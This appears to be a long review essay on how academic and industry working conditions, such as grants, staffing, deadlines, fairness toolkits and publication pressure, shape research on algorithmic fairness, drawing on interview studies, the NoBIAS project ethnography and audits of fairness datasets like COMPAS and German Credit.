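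These reports concern research in general, and there seems to be no public count of how many projects on fairness in AI have lost funding. But the subject is exposed to keyword screening. A paper that compares a model's errors for women and men can hardly avoid the word "gender", even if most of the paper is mathematics. The researchers could describe their next project as a study of "reliability across subpopulations". A sociologist studying how a lender discriminates against women cannot reword the project this way, because discrimination is its subject. Keyword screening is therefore likely to harm socially oriented research more than work on metrics.

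Nearly half of the fairness papers that Shrestha and colleagues counted had an American first author. If American laboratories switch to safer subjects, researchers in other countries could lose collaborators and reviewers.

### When the demands pull in different directions

Fujimura's theory mainly concerns how a laboratory fits its work to the world outside. Fahimi and colleagues found that the theory pays much less attention to disagreements within that world. For example, a laboratory might work with a bank on a credit model. Other computer scientists want results on public data so that they can compare methods. The bank wants an affordable model based on confidential data. The regulator will want evidence that the model does not discriminate unlawfully, but has not yet specified in detail what evidence will be enough.

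The laboratory has extra work because not everyone wants the same thing. It may have to run its experiment twice, once on the bank's records and once on a public dataset. It also has to negotiate what it can publish, and write documentation for a standard that does not exist yet.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of groups. Three outside groups form three pairs that might disagree. If the laboratory also brings in social scientists and an organisation that represents borrowers, there are five groups and ten pairs. Many pairs will get along, but somebody has to find out which. Critics who ask a laboratory to include more people may be right about what the research needs but underestimate how much coordination this requires.

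The vagueness of the word "fairness" helps at first, because a bank, a professor and an official can all sign a proposal for a fair credit model while each has something different in mind. Sociologists call such an idea a boundary object, because groups can use it together without agreeing on what it means. One interviewee said that "everyone has a different understanding of what is fair". These differences become harder to ignore once a programmer has to write a definition into the code.

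An official standard would settle some of these differences, but Fahimi and colleagues worry that it could also hinder collaboration between disciplines. A social scientist who wanted to study how a bank treats people after refusing them might find that the project partners considered fairness settled once the model had passed the required test. Fahimi and colleagues would rather see companies, regulators, computer scientists and marginalised communities agree that socially oriented work is part of what makes a project successful.

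Reaching that agreement would itself take a lot of articulation work, and they do not explain who would do it. Without a standard, the organisation with the data and the money can often choose how to interpret fairness, as the Italian bank did when it limited the number of models. A standard for procedure might be a reasonable compromise. It could require a bank to record who chose the default period and to consult borrowers about it, without prescribing a metric.

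People who have been refused loans have the least influence over a laboratory's research on fair lending. Peers can reject a researcher's paper, a bank can withdraw its data and a public funder can end a grant, but the laboratory can finish its project and publish the results without satisfying the rejected applicants. A legal-aid clinic that suspected the same bank of discrimination would start in a weaker position than the laboratory, because it would first have to get the bank's records.

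## How laboratory work steers fairness research

Banks, funders and regulators limit what a laboratory can study, and so do its payroll and schedule. The ten computer scientists whom Fahimi and colleagues interviewed spent much of their time winning grants, keeping staff employed and reading new papers. Several wanted more socially oriented research, but at each stage of a project some other task tended to take priority because it was cheaper or more urgent.

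### From a first paper to a grant

A project usually starts before it has funding. A professor in the United Kingdom said that a researcher typically becomes interested in an area, writes "a first initial paper" and then gets funding. Fahimi and colleagues see such a paper as early proof that the problem is doable.

Writing the first paper before applying for a grant probably favours computational work, although the interviewees did not say so. The laboratory has to write that paper with the people and data it already has. A doctoral student can test a new fairness metric on a public dataset without a budget, but interviewing fifty people whom a bank has refused takes money and months of preparation, which the grant would have paid for. The laboratory then bases its grant proposal on its first paper.

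Grants also pay salaries. A professor in Germany said that "the projects are just a funding tool", and that hers provided secure jobs. The British professor valued his fairness projects partly because they secured his students' future positions in research. Both also cared about the research itself.

### Fitting the topic to the staff

When a grant arrives, a laboratory often already has staff it needs to pay. Laboratories therefore assigned these people to projects and redefined the work to suit their skills. Another professor in Germany described sitting down with a group that was "somehow given because they are there" and working out what it could do. In a group of data-mining specialists, a project on fair lending can easily become a data-mining problem.

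The same professor worried about diversity. Many people in the field argue that more varied teams would help reduce bias, but a laboratory that keeps its existing staff has few posts to fill. Suppose a grant pays for three researchers, and two of the laboratory's current researchers have contracts about to end. Keeping them leaves one open post, for which a sociologist and a programmer from an underrepresented group might both apply. Without extra money, the professor's duty to her staff conflicts with her wish for a more diverse team.

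### Why user studies come last

Projects typically last three to five years. Fahimi and colleagues report that towards the end, researchers prioritised work that met the project's objectives on time and took less effort to set up. They postponed or dropped other work, including studies with users. A senior researcher in Greece said it was typical not to "get as far as to involve a real end user", and he could not think of a project that had.

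The order of the work may explain part of this. People can't try software until it is built, so a study of how they use it comes last and loses time to every earlier delay. If a three-year project plans to finish its model in 24 months but takes 30, the year planned for the user study shrinks to six months. Recruiting participants and getting ethical approval could take most of that time. If the grant does not require a user study, the laboratory can leave it out and still deliver everything it promised.

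Social research that doesn't depend on finished software is less likely to be delayed. Before anyone writes code, a team could interview people who were refused loans and use their answers to decide what to build. The team would still need someone who knows how to conduct interviews, and a project staffed around existing contracts may have nobody who does.

### Too many papers to read

Early contributors to fairness research struggled to find an audience, but by 2022 they could not keep up with the literature. The researcher in Greece said that a fashionable topic produces "more publications than you can ever read". An associate professor in the United Kingdom complained of papers that went "on and on about the same things". A Dutch professor, one of the early contributors, thought many newcomers "aim to publish rather than to do something useful".

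Established researchers may be quick to see newcomers' work as derivative, but some interviewees felt the same pressure to publish. The German professor who called projects a funding tool also said "I have to publish", although she thought better contributions mattered more than better publications. Most interviewees were full professors, and the doctoral students and temporary researchers they employ probably feel more pressure.

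When a laboratory publishes more, other researchers have more to read. To make time for it, they can easily put off learning to conduct interviews or getting to know a legal-aid clinic. A two-year study of one bank may also produce only one paper, while a student could write several in that time by varying an existing metric.

### How metrics and toolkits package fairness

Datasets and metrics suit these working conditions because researchers can easily store, share and compare them. Toolkits save even more time by supplying ready-made code. IBM's AI Fairness 360 had more than 71 metrics and nine correction methods in 2022. With such a package, a student can finish an experiment well before a grant ends.

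The package also narrows what counts as unfair. Most fairness metrics measure a model's decisions about the people in its data. For a lending model, they miss people who never applied because the bank did not advertise in their neighbourhood.

Legal detail can disappear in the same way. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for building the American 80% rule into popular toolkits. A ratio below 80% is only the start of a legal argument, but people using the toolkits can mistake it for a final verdict.

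Some researchers prefer a narrow task. A professor in Belgium told Fahimi and colleagues that computer scientists should correct the "distorted vision" in the data and address computational and statistical questions, not "political ones". This division of labour is reasonable if somebody else takes on the political questions, but a project staffed only by computer scientists may leave them unaddressed.

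### What people do with a toolkit

The clearest evidence that toolkits narrow a problem comes from Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*. They gave eleven practitioners data on pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and asked them to build a model to help teachers decide who needed tutoring. The participants then thought aloud as they tried AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn.

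Seven participants first chose to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade. Five of them switched to yes-or-no predictions once they saw that the toolkits gave more help with those. One explained that "it's easier this way". Another participant objected that the choice of problem "should not be dependent on the functionality of the toolkits".

Switching from predicting a number to predicting yes or no can hide unfairness. Suppose pupils with grades below 10 get tutoring, and a model predicts a grade of 9 for everyone in two groups. Pupils in the first group really have a 9, but those in the second have a 4. A yes-or-no model would correctly select all of them for tutoring, so comparing error rates would show no gap between the groups. The original model's predictions would be exact for the first group but five points too high for the second, which matters to a teacher deciding how much help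 each pupil needs.

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues studied whether toolkits change how people think about harm. They interviewed 30 practitioners from companies and research institutions, ten of whom had no practical experience with fairness methods. These ten planned a model to predict hospital readmissions, took a tutorial on one of two toolkits, and then worked on a similar medical task. Before the tutorial, they did not think about fairness on their own. Afterwards, they discussed unequal results and ways to reduce them.

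The toolkits had no visible effect on attention to wider concerns, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all or how the people who label training data are treated. Many participants also trusted the toolkits too much. Some applied every available metric without asking what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value. Six of the ten beginners showed this excessive trust, as did four of the nine participants with some experience and two of the eleven most experienced.

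Learning about fairness from other people seemed to help. All ten participants who had learned through researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged metrics by the case at hand, while half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at all the metrics without considering their meaning. The interviewers' questions may also have influenced the beginners, one of whom gave the discussion more credit than the toolkit. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from that of two hours of conversation about fairness.

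### Companies face some of the same constraints

Grants and academic careers cannot fully explain why researchers set social questions aside if people in companies do the same. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people at ten major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Most interviewees said their employers did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it in their own time. Some interviewees came from teams whose products had attracted bad publicity over bias, so they were probably more motivated than most.

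Most research papers tried to fix fairness problems by changing the model and treated the dataset as fixed, whereas most interviewees at companies said their teams looked to the data first. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to correct a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data. One engineer worked on essay-marking software that needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score these students fairly, but such essays were rare in the data. A company can pay to collect more essays, whereas a university laboratory that depends on a bank's records usually has to accept what the bank provides.

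Most fairness metrics require data on each person's race or sex, which many company teams did not have. One team working on automated hiring built a program to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it.

More recent interviews suggest that practitioners still often set fairness aside for deadlines and other goals. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners, including some researchers, across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025). Their invitations did not mention fairness, so the sample should include people with no special interest in it. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 participants left it out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. One participant called fairness "a cherry on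 top of the cake". Only three used fairness metrics, while eleven relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Its definition of "responsible AI" covers privacy, safety and transparency as well as fairness. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. That figure combines early and late studies, so it cannot show whether the priority has changed.

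The review does report progress since about 2023. More practitioners use toolkits, and companies have created specialist jobs. But most tools still focus on a model's outputs, and users usually become involved only after developers have settled the main features, and often through user researchers. So late involvement of users is not limited to universities. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft, and all nine had written studies of the kind they reviewed. The progress may also be greatest among specialists, which would explain why Boufaied and colleagues found so little of it.

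Both universities and companies are short of time and tend to reward results that are easy to count. Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described workplaces that valued speed, scale and measurable performance over sustained thought about ethics. For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and companies about evaluating products in industry. Competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support led people to settle for a satisfactory evaluation instead of an ideal one. A laboratory makes a similar compromise when it drops its user study to finish a project on time.

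Other pressures depend more on the setting. Company staff have to satisfy clients and meet launch dates, and a manager can block work that would delay a product. University researchers are freer to choose a subject, but they need new results to publish and new grants to keep their colleagues employed. They also rarely control the systems they study, so when they find a problem they have to persuade somebody else to fix it, while a company team may be able to change its own product.

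### Proposed remedies

Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that asking overworked researchers to do more could simply add to their workload. They suggest that researchers think harder about how they spend their time, but most of their proposals are for institutions.

One possible remedy is to write social aims into grant proposals, with enough time and money for work such as a thorough user study. The laboratory would then have promised the study, and the project's leaders would have to explain its absence. Another is for universities and the research community to reconsider what counts as a successful publication and which venues matter. Fahimi and colleagues admit that evaluation systems are to some extent self-defeating. If a university started to count partnerships with community groups, for example, some researchers would probably form partnerships in name only.

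They also want social scientists and other socially oriented participants to take a more prominent role in running projects. This could affect the timing of the work as well as its content. A sociologist who controls part of the budget can start interviews in the first year, rather than joining at the end, when they can do little more than criticise a finished model.

These changes carry a risk because computing departments tend to have more money and influence than the disciplines whose methods they might borrow. Fahimi and colleagues warn that as socially oriented research becomes easier for computer scientists, their departments could gradually absorb its methods and theories. A laboratory's researchers might then run their own interviews and see no need for a sociologist. Markus and colleagues found that computer-science teams already write a growing share of the AI literature's sentences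 about society, but that count does not show whose methods the teams use or who gets the money.

The choice of remedy affects this risk. A funder that required user studies without also requiring people trained to carry them out could speed up the takeover. Giving social scientists their own budget and a say in the project's aims would offer some protection.

### Has anyone tried them?

There is little evidence from universities. The EU project behind the interviews is a partial test, because it aimed to develop interdisciplinary methods and computer science still dominated its results. That aim was evidently not enough, but one project cannot show whether firmer commitments or more authority for social scientists would have changed the outcome.

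Some institutions have started to reconsider how they judge research. Fahimi and colleagues cite the position of KU Leuven, a Belgian university, on using metrics responsibly to assess research and researchers, but they do not report its effect. The new conference tracks for work with civil society groups give researchers somewhere to publish it, but they do not fund the months it takes.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues report that good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards some employees' performance targets, and that this has motivated people to keep documenting. Employees used to document models' performance mostly on their own initiative. However, some practitioners fear that documentation will become a box-ticking exercise. Responsible AI teams are also still short of staff.

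Only two of the 161 studies in the review used controlled experiments, so most of the evidence on these changes comes from what practitioners told researchers. A public funder could run a better test by reserving money for user research in some fairness grants but not in otherwise similar ones, then checking which projects had completed any user research by the time the grant money ran out.

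## How researchers adapt social demands to their own work

Few computer scientists can wait for funders and universities to change how they judge research. Some of the ten whom Fahimi and colleagues interviewed did smaller versions of what critics ask for, such as a few days of fieldwork or a user test with colleagues. One preferred to leave political questions to others, and another negotiated for time to work with social scientists. These strategies meet the critics' demands to different degrees.

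### Tinkering

In 1979 the sociologist Karin Knorr described much of laboratory science as tinkering. In her account, scientists usually find something that works with the equipment, skills and time they have, rather than choosing the ideal method and carrying it out. Two laboratories may therefore solve the same problem differently. Knorr was describing normal science, not criticizing it.

Fahimi and colleagues give a harmless example in which a busy supervisor holds up a hypothetical doctoral student's user study. The student changes the timetable and replaces some of the meetings with short video updates, and the study goes ahead with the same design.

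Some interviewees tinkered with the method itself, which is riskier because it can change what a study is able to find.

### Ethnography in a few days

A Dutch professor had his doctoral students carry out what he called "short ethnographic studies" at the organisations his group worked with. The students had no formal training in ethnography, and their visits lasted several days, whereas ethnographers normally stay much longer. Ethnographers also examine how their own presence and assumptions affect what they see, and they move back and forth between observations and theory. They write "thick description", which covers both what people do and what their actions mean to them.

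Brief fieldwork still meets the most basic part of the demand, which is to observe in person how a system is used. A student who sits beside a loan officer for three days might notice that the officer ignores the model's score for long-standing customers, which no public dataset would show.

A visit of a few days is too short to understand things that the people on site have trouble explaining. In *(Un)Folding Algorithmic Fairness*, Fahimi describes her fieldwork at a credit-scoring company from October 2021 to January 2023. The company had removed gender from its data in 2016. Its staff struggled to understand how gender still related to the scores, and Fahimi struggled to understand what gender fairness meant to them. A student visiting for three days might have heard that the model does not use gender and seen no reason to ask more.

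The choice of site matters too. Students who visit a bank meet its employees but not the people it has refused, however long they stay.

### Colleagues and associations in place of users

A researcher at a German laboratory wanted to know how users perceived a system he was helping to design. He asked his colleagues rather than running a qualitative study, which would have meant deciding whom to ask, finding them and arranging interviews.

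Colleagues can spot a confusing label or a missing button, but they already know how such systems work and have nothing at stake in the result. Suppose 90% of computer scientists would understand a bank's automatic explanation of a refusal, but only 50% of applicants would. Researchers who tested the explanation on ten colleagues would probably conclude that it was clear. Testing it on a hundred colleagues would estimate the 90% more precisely, but still wouldn't show how many applicants understand it.

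Colleagues are also poor substitutes for non-experts in judging what is fair. According to *I think this is fair* (2025), data scientists and other experts usually choose which characteristics to protect, which metric to use and how large a gap between groups to tolerate, and their choices rarely match what other people value. A researcher who consults only fellow experts is unlikely to notice the mismatch.

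Interviewees used the word "user" both for people affected by a model and for employees of partner companies who might use the model to make decisions. These groups can have different needs. A bank clerk may want a quick answer, while an applicant wants a way to challenge it. A project that tests its software only with clerks can truthfully report that it involved users, even if no applicants tried it.

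Several interviewees wanted a larger role for the people AI systems might harm. They mostly reached these people through civil society organisations that joined their projects as partners. A senior researcher in Greece described a project whose partners included government-affiliated organisations for disabled users of a product.

Consulting an organisation that represents affected people preserves more of the demand than consulting colleagues does. Unlike a person who tests software for an hour, its staff hear the same complaint from many people, can attend project meetings for years and can object with some authority. But representatives may play down disagreements among their members, and some affected people may not belong to any organisation. For instance, applicants who don't know that a model refused them have no reason to complain about it to a borrowers' association. An organisation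 with government ties might also hesitate to criticise a system that a ministry wants to use.

Fahimi and colleagues do not report whether any of these partners changed a system's design. They found that researchers still saw user studies as an extra task rather than a normal part of computer science.

### Leaving politics to others

The Belgian professor who wanted computer scientists to avoid "political" questions accepted the demand to correct distortions in the data and rejected the rest. He declined to do social research rather than tinker with it, so the resulting papers could not be mistaken for social research.

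*Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), published five years before the interviews, presents a more cooperative version of this position. It says that machine learning researchers "do not intend to judge what behavior is fair or not", and that it makes no essential difference to their methods whether the discrimination concerns race or age, or happens at work or in housing. But it calls experts in law and social science essential for setting general principles. The Belgian professor, by contrast, wanted computer science to be more independent of both socially oriented researchers and political actors.

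A strict division is hard to maintain because correcting a distortion requires an idea of what the undistorted data would look like. In the earlier loan example, 20 of the 100 people in Group B would repay. Suppose the bank charges Group B higher interest, and ten more would repay at the normal rate. The accurate prediction is then 20 repayers under the bank's existing terms and 30 under equal terms. A researcher has to choose one as the target, and the choice depends partly on whether the bank's pricing is acceptable.

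Analysts can also disagree when they share the same data and question. *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that gave 29 research teams the same records of footballers' skin colour and red cards. The teams used a wide range of statistical techniques and reached very different results.

*Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) argues that no single discipline can achieve fairness in algorithms. It rejects a legal argument that only law and public policy can correct historical inequalities and that machine learning can only preserve them. Lawmakers need computer scientists to tell them, for example, when two legal aims are mathematically incompatible, and computer scientists need legal guidance on which social preferences a model should respect.

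### Bargaining for time

An associate professor in the United Kingdom tried to change the conditions in his laboratory by taking responsibility for doing more research with social scientists and other specialists. In his experience, such collaborations did not happen by themselves. He said a researcher has to "negotiate and have a more active role" to protect the work that matters to them.

This strategy preserves more of the critics' demand than the others because people trained in social research can do that work. But it depends heavily on one professor's standing and persistence. A doctoral student has much less bargaining power, and the arrangement may end when the professor moves to another university.

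A professor in Germany thought the field should stop treating fairness as "just another machine learning problem" and return to basic questions, such as why datasets record gender as one of two values. But she added, "I don't know how this perspective can come." A colleague from gender studies could have suggested where to start, but a laboratory must first find and pay such a colleague.

### A first step or a substitute?

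Fahimi and colleagues say that researchers adapted social methods to avoid extra planning and coordination. They describe much of the resulting engagement as superficial but leave open what it might lead to.

The field's history gives some reason for optimism. The first fairness experiments were improvised too, and within about ten years they had grown into a recognised speciality. A student who has spent three days at an insurance company knows whom to call there, and may ask for a trained ethnographer in the next grant proposal. Most laboratories would probably do no ethnography at all if the only alternative were a full one.

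Fairness papers have also come to focus more often on particular domains, such as health or employment. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, which covers 1,570 papers, reports that 12% of those published in 2016 did so, compared with 28% in 2023. To count as work on criminal justice, a paper had to go beyond testing a method on the COMPAS records, for example by consulting experts or considering the relevant law. However, the review classified papers by their titles and abstracts. It also included legal research, which is more likely to focus on one domain, so a growing share of legal papers could explain part of the increase.

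Other computer scientists could rerun early fairness experiments, find their weaknesses and publish something better. Short ethnographies lack this advantage. Reviewers at a data-mining conference are unlikely to be able to tell good fieldwork from bad, so a student's first attempt may never receive useful criticism.

A reduced version of social research can also make the full version look unnecessary. If a final report lists an "ethnographic study" and a "user evaluation", a funder may conclude that the laboratory has done its social research and see no need to pay for more. This would be a small example of the absorption that John-Mathews and his colleagues describe, in which answering criticism makes further criticism harder.

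*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* reports that many computer scientists in its sample listed "Law" among their areas of expertise, mostly because fairness has legal implications, not because they worked on any legislation. An official who counted disciplines would mistake a team of these computer scientists for an interdisciplinary one.

Deciding between the two views would require following the same laboratories through several projects. Fahimi and colleagues interviewed people in a single year, and Paderborn University's list of Fahimi's publications, which runs to 2026, includes no follow-up.

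It probably matters how researchers describe what they did and whether anyone with training sees the results. Readers can see that a proper study is still needed if researchers write "we asked six colleagues," but not if they write "we conducted a user study." A social scientist who reads the students' field notes can tell them what they missed.

### Two social scientists inside NoBIAS

The interviews came from NoBIAS, a project that ran from January 2020 to June 2024 under an EU programme for training researchers. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi studied the same project from the inside. Their chapter does not name it, but it gives the same grant number as the interview study.

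Kinder-Kurlanda was one of the principal investigators, and Fahimi held one of the 15 doctoral posts, which universities and research centres filled between August 2020 and March 2021. In February 2022 the two emailed six questions to the other 14 students, 12 of whom had projects in computer science and two in law. They asked the students:

- why they had applied for the post
- what motivated them to work on algorithmic fairness
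- how they were trying to reduce bias, as a problem for science and for society
- what exactly they did
- who would benefit
- what might change as a result

All 14 replied, promptly and in detail.

Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi were participants in NoBIAS as well as observers, and they had thought about the conditions of their work before the project began. In an earlier project, the ethnographer had to make sure that the computer scientists' technology would be useful where they planned to introduce it, which clashed with the open-ended questions that ethnographers usually ask. The NoBIAS proposal did not tie the social scientists' tasks to the needs of any technical solution. The British professor was bargaining for something similar, but in NoBIAS it was settled before the project started.

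They had less control over the project as a whole. Its job advertisements promised "novel methods for AI-based decision-making without bias", a compromise the partners had negotiated. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi thought this wording made some kinds of work seem more obvious than others. Building a dataset free of a certain bias fitted the description well, but studying who gains power by using algorithms did not.

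### What the students hoped to change

The students wanted good jobs, but they all said meaningful work mattered to them too. One hoped the research would "do some good to society". Another, a computer scientist, wanted to promote human rights in areas where organisations use automated decisions.

Each student could make progress on a small scale by improving a tool according to a standard they considered fair. One checked datasets for imbalances and added constraints to model training. Another tried to express mathematically how people perceive characteristics such as race or sex, so that an algorithm could take this into account. Others studied bias in images, or whether software for detecting faked videos worked equally well for different groups.

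As the project went on, these improvements began to seem insufficient. In meetings, students asked whether a situation would be fair even if they could remove every bias from the algorithm used in it. One computer scientist wrote that researchers sometimes want to "measure the un-measurable", and that a purely technical approach perpetuates the harms it is supposed to reduce.

Career requirements also limited what the students could do. "After all, we all will be assessed as computer scientists," one wrote. A paper written with a lawyer might count for little towards a computer science doctorate. Students also had to produce what the EU grant required and develop solutions for industry partners. A principal investigator saw a related problem with the way projects work. What people consider fair changes as society does, so a team cannot declare the problem solved and move on.

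Some students looked for other outlets, and one started a feminist reading group that most of the others eventually joined. Students and senior researchers pressed for speakers with critical views at training events. In some discussions, "fairness" came to include how the project divided money between disciplines and how much say junior researchers had.

A few questioned whether organisations should use machine learning for such decisions at all, but the computer scientists kept building algorithms. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi doubt that anyone could earn a computer-science doctorate in this area without a new algorithm to test or apply.

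The reading group fits both views of tinkering. It brought computer scientists into regular contact with feminist research, which they might not otherwise have read. It also required few resources, and project members could mention it in an official report without anyone changing an algorithm.

### How lawyers and computer scientists worked together

Early in the project, other members seemed to expect the two social scientists to supply a shared definition of fairness. None emerged, and members agreed to let several meanings coexist. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi describe the discussions as non-confrontational. The same person might use "fairness" to mean gender-just decisions in one piece of work and correcting unrepresentative images in another.

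This flexibility was practical because definitions did not transfer well. A formula for unrepresentative images is of little use to a law student who wants companies to be more open about their systems. If members had needed to agree on a definition first, they might never have started.

*Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's service for publicising research results, gives an example of cooperation. A NoBIAS researcher working on legal questions found that it was possible to collect data about race, despite the legal restrictions, if the data was used only to reduce bias and not to select people.

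The lawyer and the computer scientist could work together without sharing an idea of fairness. A lawyer can treat fairness as what discrimination and privacy law requires, while a computer scientist treats it as a small gap between groups. The computer scientist learned from the legal answer which data to use, and the lawyer found a question worth studying in the technical need.

The example comes from the project's manager, who had reason to present it favourably, and the article does not identify the algorithms that improved. But there is other evidence of the legal research. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers 2020 and 2021, says that the doctoral researcher Ioanna Papageorgiou was about to finish a study of whether the law allows the use of personal data to remove bias from training data.

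Fourteen of the doctoral researchers, including Fahimi, later co-wrote the Alvarez et al. paper with Salvatore Ruggieri of Pisa. They describe the project as a "legal layer" alongside a "bias management layer" and say that its aim was never a single framework. They also include a section on the option of not using AI, which is close to the most demanding request that critics make of laboratories, but they present it as advice to others.

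### Boundary object or empty word?

Fahimi and colleagues suggest that fairness may work as a boundary object, something flexible enough for different groups to use in their own ways but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, where amateur collectors and professional biologists worked with the same specimens for different reasons.

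Others regard fairness as an empty word because so many people can give it their own meaning that it commits nobody to anything. A rough way to test this view is to ask whether one group's understanding of fairness can ever give another group a reason to change its work.

Wolfgang Nejdl, the coordinator of the NoBIAS project, told CORDIS that computer scientists had tried to reduce bias through technical changes, and that the question was now whether those changes complied with the law. This suggests that a lawyer could object to a method that a computer scientist considered fair.

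There are also signs that the demand for fairness can be empty. According to Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi, everyone in the project could achieve something they considered fair. They report that members questioned one another's definitions, but they give no example of a method that the project abandoned as a result. They also ask whether researchers who develop fair metrics and explanations are fending off critics and so helping to preserve existing practices.

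*Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness differently, as an "essentially contested" concept, which means that people can agree on it in the abstract and still disagree about what it requires. Most people would accept, for example, that a bank should treat similar applicants alike, but they may disagree about whether two applicants with the same income are similar if one has wealthy parents who could help with repayments. In this view, the disagreement is part of the subject and people have to argue about it, whereas a boundary object is useful because it lets them get on with their work before they have settled the argument.

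Leaving the argument for later causes problems. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the bitterness over COMPAS to people using "fairness" to mean different things without making clear how they were assessing it. The paper proposes a shared set of questions instead of a single definition, so that people from different disciplines can state what they mean and find out where they disagree.

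NoBIAS could tolerate a loose concept of fairness because each student had a separate project. Fairness worked as a boundary object while members planned and shared research. The word would be closer to empty in a claim that the project as a whole had made AI fairer, because members had no common standard for judging that claim. A court that uses COMPAS has less freedom to leave the concept loose, since it has one score for each defendant and must decide whether to detain that person.

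This looseness may also be temporary. Selbst and colleagues compare machine-learning fairness to a new technology, which different groups at first understand differently, until one understanding wins and the design settles. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi use this comparison but saw no such settlement in NoBIAS. One of its computer-science students suspected that a unified definition of fairness might not exist.

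Official standards could force researchers to address demands for fairness. Xenidis and Fahimi (2025), in *Standardising Equality in the Algorithmic Society?*, point out that the EU has long used technical standards for product safety, but that the AI Act is the first law to rely on them to protect fundamental rights such as equality. They propose studying how this will change what equality means in practice. A related working group at CAIS, a German research centre, is examining how the experts who write standards turn fairness and bias into measurable requirements.

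### How much the two studies overlap

The interviews and the ethnography describe similar frustrations, but they share two authors and a project. CORDIS lists two other members of the interview team, Mayra Russo and Kristen Scott, among the project's doctoral researchers. All 14 students replied to the email, so Russo and Scott presumably answered the questions too.

The agreement between the studies still suggests that senior researchers and students in this network felt some of the same pressures, but it does not show that researchers elsewhere feel them. The evidence from outside the network is more scattered and concerns particular substitutes. It includes the computer scientists who listed law as their expertise, and the finding by Deng, Balayn and colleagues that companies often involve users late and through specialist user researchers.

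Fahimi has studied a company as well as universities. In *Friction in explainable AI*, Fahimi and Kinder-Kurlanda (2024) studied a credit agency that faced demands to be open about a scoring system it treated as a trade secret. The agency designed a public tool that gives people information about the algorithm and explains it.

The tool keeps and drops much the same things as the laboratory strategies. The public gets an explanation, but the agency still decides what to reveal, so outsiders may not be able to check whether the explanation is complete. Fahimi and Kinder-Kurlanda conclude that such technical solutions settle these conflicts only temporarily. Their study extends the pattern to an organisation under commercial pressure, although the same two people made the observations in both settings.

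## What published experiments and laboratory observation show

The interviews and the NoBIAS ethnography depend largely on what researchers said about their work. Published experiments offer a separate check, because anyone can look up which data a team used and try to repeat the result. Several researchers have checked fairness papers this way. Sociologists have also watched AI laboratories at work, though mostly ones that study other problems.

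### Who is missing from the experiments

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 142 papers published between 2014 and June 2021. They counted each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, giving 280 experiments on 36 datasets. All the datasets were tables, like a lender's records. Two of them, the American income dataset known as Adult and the COMPAS records, accounted for more than half of the experiments.

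To see whom these experiments left out, Simson and colleagues listed the characteristics that discrimination law protects, using six international human rights documents and American and European rules on lending and hiring. All eight sources protect religion, but none of the 36 datasets recorded it. Three datasets recorded disability or health, but no experiment used that information to compare groups.

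Privacy law explains part of this, since European rules restrict the use of data on religion and health, but it does not explain why researchers so rarely check whether a model treats poor people unfairly. Many datasets include wealth or income, but researchers usually treat it as an ordinary input or as the outcome to predict. Simson and colleagues suspect that people also see poverty as something individuals deserve or can change, unlike race.

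Researchers also removed people who were in the data. The COMPAS records sort defendants into six racial categories. Of the 59 papers that explained how they handled race, only one kept all six, while 38 deleted some defendants and 20 merged categories. Fifty-three papers ended up with two groups, most often Black and white defendants. Only the paper that kept all six categories had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants. The other 58 papers therefore could not have shown whether a tool treated Native Americans worse than everyone else.

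Researchers may delete small groups from their data because many fairness methods are simplest to explain and test with two groups. Error rates for very small groups are also unreliable. Simson and colleagues would rather researchers report that uncertainty than delete the groups.

### One bank dataset, seven experiments

Readers often cannot tell what a team did with its data. Source code was available for only 39% of the 280 experiments. In half of the 262 experiments that involved prediction, readers had to guess which information the model used or could not work it out.

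Better documentation would at least expose mistakes. Ten of the 22 papers that used the German Credit dataset reported extracting each applicant's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it. The error is common enough that a researcher who follows earlier papers will probably repeat it.

Simson and colleagues used data from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing to test how much researchers' choices about how to use a dataset matter. The task is to predict which customers will open a savings deposit after a call. Nine papers had used this dataset in seven different ways. They differed in which of two versions of the data they used, whether they treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and how they divided ages into groups.

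The team trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them twice, once by F1, a score that balances missed customers against false alarms, and once by fairness, measured as the gap between groups in how often a model correctly identified people who opened a deposit. The team compared the rankings across versions using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.747 for F1 and 0.04 for fairness. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second least fair on another.

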